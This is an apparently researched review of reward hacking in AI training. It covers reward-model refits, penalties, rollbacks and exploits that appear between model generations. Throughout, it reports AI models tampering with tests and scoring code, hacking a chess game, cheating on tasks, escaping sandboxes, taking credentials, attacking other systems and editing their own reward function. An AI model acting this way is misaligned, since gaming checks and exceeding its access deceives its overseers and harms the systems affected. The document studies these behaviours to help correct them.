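Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, left the reward model unchanged and corrected its scores during training. They trained a policy to act as a counsellor, using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. Every five steps, a separate language model read 32 recent outputs and could propose a penalty for an undesirable behaviour that the reward model seemed to reward. A judge checked every output against the current list of penalties and subtracted 0.5 from its score for each match.

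With the reward model alone, the policy's score on an external counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 over the last quarter of the 200-step run. With the penalties, it averaged 3.84 over the same period. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose similarly in both runs until a penalty for it took effect in the second. In the run without penalties, it reached about 60%.

Frequent checks can still miss rare behaviour. The proposer needed evidence from at least two of the 16 prompts whose outputs it read. If outputs are independent, a behaviour with 10% prevalence has an 84% chance of appearing often enough in one check, but one with 2% prevalence has only a 13% chance.

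Baldo and colleagues also tried a single large refit. They added about 15,000 comparisons targeting the discovered behaviours to the original 30,000, then trained a policy against the new reward model. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the behaviours the policy exploited were new. Wang and colleagues warned of this kind of shift in their survey of reward hacking. The refit raised the reward model's accuracy on ordinary test comparisons only from 78.5% to 78.6%, which suggests that this accuracy is a poor guide to how easily a policy can exploit the model.

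| Experiment | Schedules | Other differences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooper* | frozen, or updated with the policy | none described | frozen model led to a collapse |
| Asghari and colleagues | one fit, every 400 batches, or every batch | restarts, training pairs and reinforcement signal | repeated updates did better |
| Ye and Benton, stories | every 500 or 800 steps | number of evaluations | 800 steps with more data did better |
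| Ackermann and colleagues | every 10,000 to 100,000 samples | number of resets; no new labels | longer intervals did better |
| Baldo and colleagues | one refit, or new penalties every 5 steps | type of correction | frequent penalties did better |

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the refit interval on a sudden exploit. A suitable test would plant an exploit with a known transition width and vary only the interval, keeping the total number of fresh labels and the rule for continuing the policy the same.

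### Why a late refit can fail

Wolf and colleagues' experiments also include corrections that came after the policy had over-optimized. When they restarted the policy from the original checkpoint each round, the reference reward improved with every round. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it over-optimized again in the second round, and its average reference reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds despite two more refits. Starting from an interpolated policy helped on average, but the most over-optimized runs still did not recover.

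The restarted and continued policies both used reward models trained on samples from every round. But each policy generated the answers for its own refits, so the continued policy may also have had worse reward models. Ye and Benton saw a similar problem with proxies that they corrected by rewriting a prompt. After 350 steps of optimization, the rewritten prompts generally failed to restore the proxy's initial agreement with the expert. Because over-optimization was hard to reverse, they checked for it every 50 steps and stopped to correct the proxy if the expert's scores had fallen significantly.

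Wolf and colleagues attribute the failed recovery to a loss of diversity in the policy's outputs. Even a perfect proxy can reinforce honest work only if the policy still produces some. If 99% of outputs use an exploit, a group of 16 has an 85% chance of containing no honest output. At 99.9%, the chance is 98%. If the corrected proxy gives all the exploits the same low score, such a group provides no training signal. Because honest work is now rare, the policy needs another search phase to find it.

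In the logistic growth model, a later refit takes longer to suppress the exploit, even without a search phase. Suppose a refit reverses the exploit's advantage, so that its log-odds fall by 0.23 per step. Bringing prevalence below 10% takes about 2 steps if it was 15% at the refit, 10 steps if it was 50%, and 40 steps if it was 99.9%. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, switching to a complete test suite cut hacking quickly, but most outputs were still free of hacks at the time of the switch.

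### Resetting the KL reference

Moving the KL penalty's reference to the current policy leaves the policy unchanged, but the penalty no longer pulls it back towards the original policy. In the summarization experiments, Ackermann and colleagues raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% by moving the reference without refitting the reward model. Their full method reached 71.7% with three reward models. Moving the reference without a refit therefore achieved about two-thirds of the full method's improvement, although each figure comes from a single run.

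Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that moving the reference led training to flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate. They explain this by linking a reward model's accuracy to the flatness of the optimum the policy reaches.

After a late refit, however, moving the reference to the current policy can help the exploit persist. Suppose the corrected proxy scores honest work 0.2 higher than the exploit, and the penalty has weight 0.1. At the optimum, the exploit's log-odds are then 2 below their value in the reference policy. Prevalence falls to 0.14% if the reference is the original policy, with the exploit in 1% of outputs, but only to 93% if it is the current policy, with the exploit in 99%. Wolf and colleagues' penalty was a thousand times weaker than this,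 so the penalty probably does not explain their failed recoveries.

### Habits that outlast their reward

Some behaviour persists after training stops rewarding it. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling run, rarer undesirable behaviours disappeared within a few steps of being penalised, but the most common ones continued at low rates until the end.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) compares correcting a hack with preventing it. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to tamper with files during fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. Penalties during reinforcement learning brought hacking below 20%. When the researchers instead removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The penalties also helped on coding problems outside the training set, but larger penalties still left a hacking rate of 15% on one benchmark, down from 38%.

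A habit can also spread beyond the tasks that rewarded it. Mythos Preview wrote notes to "the reviewer" even when the prompt mentioned no reviewer, a habit that had spread from environments whose prompts did mention one. Removing the original reward would not necessarily discourage the notes elsewhere.

Anthropic later tested how far such effects can go by training a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. Before this training, it had not misbehaved to that degree in the cybersecurity simulations. Anthropic also found that alignment training can substantially reduce reward hacking, so such habits are not necessarily permanent. But fixing the 80 environments would only remove the reward for further hacking, and might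 leave the wider misbehaviour in place.

### What each correction discards

Anthropic's three-day rollback of Mythos Preview in February 2026 corrected both the policy and the training environments. Without changes to the environments, the rollback would have exposed an almost identical policy to the same rewards. Anthropic did not compare the result with a run that changed only the environments, so it is unclear whether the rollback was necessary.

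| Correction | What it discards | What remains in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Refit and continue | no policy training | all recent skills, the exploit and any related habits |
| Refit and interpolate | part of the recent change in the policy | some of the recent skills and possibly some of the exploit |
| Refit and roll back | all policy training since the checkpoint | skills and habits from before the checkpoint |
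| Refit and reset | all reinforcement learning | only what the original policy could do |

Resetting discards more of the policy's training than any other option. In Wolf and colleagues' runs with restarts, the final policy had received only 6,000 of the 24,000 training steps, because each reset discarded the previous round. The policies produced by the other 18,000 steps still supplied comparisons for later reward models. Developers who roll back a policy should likewise keep the outputs from the discarded period, because the restored policy may almost never produce the exploit, and fresh samples could contain too few examples for the refit.

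A rollback also has to go back far enough. If an exploit's log-odds grew by 0.23 per step and its prevalence is now 99%, the exploit would still appear in half of the outputs from a checkpoint saved 20 steps earlier. Getting back to 1% would mean discarding 40 steps. If developers had caught the exploit at 15%, they would have had to discard only about 12. Frequent refits can therefore reduce the number of steps lost in a rollback, if developers also save checkpoints often enough.

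## Jumps between model generations

A rollback works only if the run has a checkpoint from before the exploit spread. A new model may not have one, because the exploit may already be common in the first outputs that developers sample from it. In that case, no refit interval within the run could have caught the rise. The gap in capability between the new model and the previous one matters instead, along with any changes in how the developers trained it.

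### Exploits that appear with size

The idea that reward hacking can jump as models become more capable goes back to Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. They wrote nine flawed proxies for these environments. Some gave part of the goal too little weight, some replaced the goal with a related measure, and one measured traffic only near a junction.

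The researchers trained the agents on the proxy and then scored them with the true reward. They repeated this with neural networks of different widths and depths. Depending on the environment, the largest network had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Environment | Proxies tested | True reward fell as size increased | True reward fell sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
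| COVID | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Glucose | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

In the best-known example, the agent controls cars that join a highway from a ramp. The goal is a short average commute, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small agents merge and slow the other traffic slightly, while large agents stop their cars on the ramp and never merge.

The proxy rewards this because it measures average speed. Suppose there are 20 cars, one of which the agent controls. If the agent's car merges, all 20 travel at 18 metres per second. If it stays still on the ramp, the other 19 travel at 20 metres per second, which raises the average to 19 even though the agent's car never arrives.

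The glucose agents changed more gradually. Larger ones lowered the patient's medical risk, which was the proxy, but used more insulin, so the treatment cost more.

Pan and colleagues found that most of the proxies they checked correlated positively with the true reward, even for agents that exploited them. Only average speed on the merging highway correlated negatively. Developers who looked for a poor correlation would therefore have found the fault in this proxy but missed the faults in the others.

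These sharp drops appear as model size increases. Each point on the plots is a separately trained agent, so the drops are jumps between model generations and don't show that anything happened suddenly during a run. Pan and colleagues varied training time in one experiment, using Riverraid and a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued. This change happened within a run, so a refit could have interrupted it.

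### Real and apparent discontinuities

Researchers have long disagreed about similar jumps in what language models can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described tasks on which performance stays near random until models reach some critical scale, then rises well above random, and called this a phase transition that nobody would have foreseen from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers measure performance.

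"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" presents a mathematical model in which the chance of getting a single token right rises smoothly with model size. If a task requires L correct tokens and errors are independent, the chance of success is the single-token chance raised to the power L. With ten tokens, raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 90% raises the success rate from 0.1% to 35%. On four-digit addition, accuracy in the GPT-3 family seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly with model size. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

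Schaeffer and colleagues also blamed sparse data. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test with 100 questions, so a small model can seem to lack an ability it has. There are also few large models, with wide gaps in size between them. The GPT-3 family had four sizes, and the largest, with 175 billion parameters, was 26 times the size of the next largest, with 6.7 billion.

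The first explanation fits Pan and colleagues' results poorly, because speed and commute time are continuous. Sparse sampling of model sizes is harder to rule out, because any set of separately trained models leaves gaps between sizes, and a smooth but steep curve across a gap can look the same as a true jump.

There is also good reason to expect exploit prevalence to rise steeply with capability. Xu proved that a policy that strictly maximises its reward switches completely when another behaviour starts to earn more. Suppose an exploit's advantage over honest work rises steadily with capability, from −0.05 in one model to +0.05 in the next, and that an entropy bonus has weight 0.01. Prevalence in fully trained policies then rises from 0.7% to 99.3%. Three evenly spaced models in between would have prevalences of 8%, 50% and 92%. Without the entropy bonus, prevalence would jump discontinuously,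 however many models were added in between.

Several replies to Schaeffer and colleagues report jumps that remain under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results for checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score (a squared error on the predicted probabilities) all began to improve only once pre-training loss fell below a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, which would be unlikely if each change came from a poor choice of measure.

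The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for emergence. Results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models would give a score of 8.5, too low to count as emergent, despite the jump from 20% to 90%. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

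*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests another way an apparent jump could arise. Models trained with different random seeds fell into separate clusters of good and bad performance, even under a continuous measure. If exploits behave like this, comparing one model of each size could be misleading. Suppose 30% of seeds lead to hacking at one size and 50% at the next. A single run at each size then has a 35% chance of producing a clean model followed by a hacking one, and a 15% chance of the reverse. Either result would look like a jump between generations, although the underlying probability of hacking rose by only 20 percentage points.

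The dispute matters more for forecasting than for refitting. A test suite gives reward only when an exploit works completely, so training rewards exploits by the all-or-nothing measure. If the underlying skill improves smoothly, developers may be able to predict the jump in prevalence, but it is just as large.

### Rates that rise and fall between models

Reward hacking has increased in some recent models and decreased in others. In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described OpenAI's o3 tampering with scoring code and looking up stored answers. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, had the impression that o3 did this substantially more often than earlier models, but had not measured the difference.

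*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a Palisade Research experiment in which two OpenAI models had to win against a chess engine they could not beat fairly. The earlier model, o1-preview, attempted to hack the game in 36% of runs, and o3 hacked it in 88%.

Other cheating rates have fallen between generations. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios of ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 14.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for its successor, Opus 5.5. The uncertainty interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the size of the fall is unclear. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and its Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5%.

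The largest fall is in a related behaviour, taking credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Pogorelec (2026) reports on Anthropic's tests of this in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Chess against an unbeatable engine | o1-preview, 36% (attempts) | o3, 88% |
| Gray Swan's cheating scenarios | Claude Opus 5, 14.1% | Claude Opus 5.5, 4.1% |
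| Leaving a weakened sandbox | Claude Mythos 5, 39% | Claude Mythos 5.2, 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 is also the more capable model. Mozilla found that it roughly doubled the results of its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, in searches for security flaws in Firefox. However, its outputs mentioned suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models, so its rate in real use could be higher.

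None of these comparisons isolates capability, because the developers also changed the training data, the environments and the alignment training. Pan and colleagues held those fixed and varied only network size. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* compared models on cybersecurity tasks and found no clear trend between capability and attempted cheating, though every model attempted to cheat at least some of the time. The institute concluded that training methods, including alignment training, substantially affect the rate. A more capable model can therefore have a lower rate, but the drop shows only that the combined changes worked on that test.

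The choice of test can also matter more than the choice of model. METR found that o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on one set of software tasks and more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks, where it could usually see the whole scoring function. On one research task, it eventually hacked in every run.

A small change in prompt wording between generations could also create an apparent jump or hide a real one. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess as a test of its "ability", and the model used a chess engine in all 20 runs. When the prompt defined the model's own ability as its own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five runs.

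### Starting with an exploit or learning it faster

Most of these figures describe finished models. A jump between two finished models could have happened in either of two ways, each requiring a different response.

The new model may already produce the exploit before reinforcement learning starts, perhaps because it learned it from fine-tuning data, as in *Countdown-Code*. Or it may start with the same exploit rate as the older model but learn the exploit faster. The table compares the two cases using the logistic growth model and training runs of 100 steps. The older model starts with the exploit in 0.1% of its outputs, and the log-odds of the exploit rise by 0.05 per step.

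| Model | Prevalence at start | Growth in log-odds per step | Prevalence after 4 steps | Prevalence after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.1% | 13% |
| New, learns faster | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.1% | 96% |
| New, starts with the exploit | 40% | 0.05 | 45% | 99% |

The two jumps, from 13% to 96% or 99%, look similar when only the finished models are compared. But the faster learner still passes through every intermediate prevalence during training. Its exploit takes about 47 steps to reach 10% and has a transition width of 44 steps. By the T/w bound, refitting every 4 steps would limit the rise between refits to 10 points. This jump is therefore an ordinary transition within a run, and the developers only need to shorten the old refit interval to match the new width.

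The model that starts at 40% gives them no such opportunity. But its exploit is easy to find, because a sample of 100 outputs taken before training would contain about 40 examples of it. The main danger is that developers assume the old proxy is still good enough and start training without checking such a sample.

Pan and colleagues' results probably belong to the faster-learning case. Their agents began with random parameters, so a large agent had to learn during its own run that blocking the ramp raised its proxy reward. The sharp drop between sizes is therefore compatible with a gradual rise inside that run. Whether refits could have corrected the proxy in time depends on the width of the transition within the run, which plots of finished agents can't show.

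Current language models can start with a much higher rate of cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave tasks to teams of agents based on six frontier models and told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before any agent had seen a teammate's work, 33% cheated. Developers who used such a model as the starting policy for similar tasks would begin with a rate far above the 0.09% at which Qwen3-4B first replaced its tests.

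The starting rate also depends on what an agent has seen. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Vaid obtained these increases by changing what the agents read, without retraining them between rounds. Testing agents in isolation could therefore greatly understate how often a new model would cheat in a team.

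### Shorter steps between models

A shorter step between generations could mean a smaller increase in capability. Developers could train models of intermediate size, look for exploits in each one and refit the proxy before training the next. Three intermediate sizes would split GPT-3's last step, a factor of 26, into four equal factors of about 2.3. If every model trained on the same amount of data, training the three extra models would take about 72% as much computing power as training the largest one.

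Intermediate models would help if prevalence rises steeply but continuously with size. In the entropy-bonus example, three of them reduced the largest rise from 99 points to 42. They would help less if the outcome depends mostly on the random seed, and not at all if prevalence jumps discontinuously. Capability also depends on more than size. Pan and colleagues found that giving a traffic agent finer control of its acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. A new tool or a longer working session could presumably have the same effect on a language model of unchanged size.

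Testing intermediate checkpoints of the new model requires no extra training run. The results on pre-training loss suggest that these tests could catch some changes that look like jumps between finished models. If an ability appears once the loss falls below a threshold, the new model crosses that threshold during pre-training, and developers can test checkpoints from before and after the crossing. However, the evidence comes from exam questions, and an exploit may be harder to detect in a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions or use tools.

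Developers can also refit the proxy on the new model's outputs before its full training begins. This suits a model that starts with the exploit. If 40% of 2,000 sampled answers used the exploit, the refit would have about 800 examples to learn from. If the new model only learns faster, the same sample would contain about two. In that case, developers could train a disposable copy against the old proxy until the exploit becomes common, refit the proxy on the copy's outputs, and start the real run from the untouched model. Training the copy would take about 50 steps for the faster learner in the table, half the length of the full run. A short pilot on a representative set of tasks might still miss exploits that take longer to emerge.

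How developers correct one model affects whether the correction carries over to the next. When a monitor detects an exploit, METR recommends repairing the scoring function instead of punishing the model, because punishment risks producing disguised hacks. The repair also still applies when the next model is trained, whereas a separately trained successor would have to relearn any habit of avoiding the exploit.

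Forecasting the new model's exploits from smaller models would take the fewest resources. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument gives some reason to think this might work. Suppose an exploit requires ten steps, and three smaller models complete each step 50%, 60% and 70% of the time. Their overall success rates are 0.1%, 0.6% and 2.8%, which look negligible. But if the per-step rate keeps improving and reaches 90%, the exploit will work in 35% of attempts. Developers who tracked the individual steps would have some warning. Deng and colleagues' simulator made forecasts of this kind, but it needed the larger model's starting probabilities.

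Such forecasts work only for exploits that somebody has thought to measure. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety. Nobody would have predicted from the small highway agents' success rates that a large agent would block the ramp, because the small agents used a different strategy. A more direct check is to script the suspicious behaviour by hand and see how the proxy scores it. A scripted car that refuses to merge would have revealed the fault in the speed proxy before anyone trained a large agent, although someone would first have had to think of that behaviour.

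Pan and colleagues also tested three detectors that need no description of the exploit. They compare a new agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people have checked and trust, and flag large differences. Accuracy was the chance that a detector would rank a problematic agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The best result on any task was 89%, but on the highway-merging proxy the detectors scored only 53%, 55% and 71%, and each fell below 60% on at least one task. Detection is hard partly because a more capable agent should act differently from a weaker one. The difference between their actions reflects both improvement and exploitation, so a person still has to examine the new behaviour to decide which it is.
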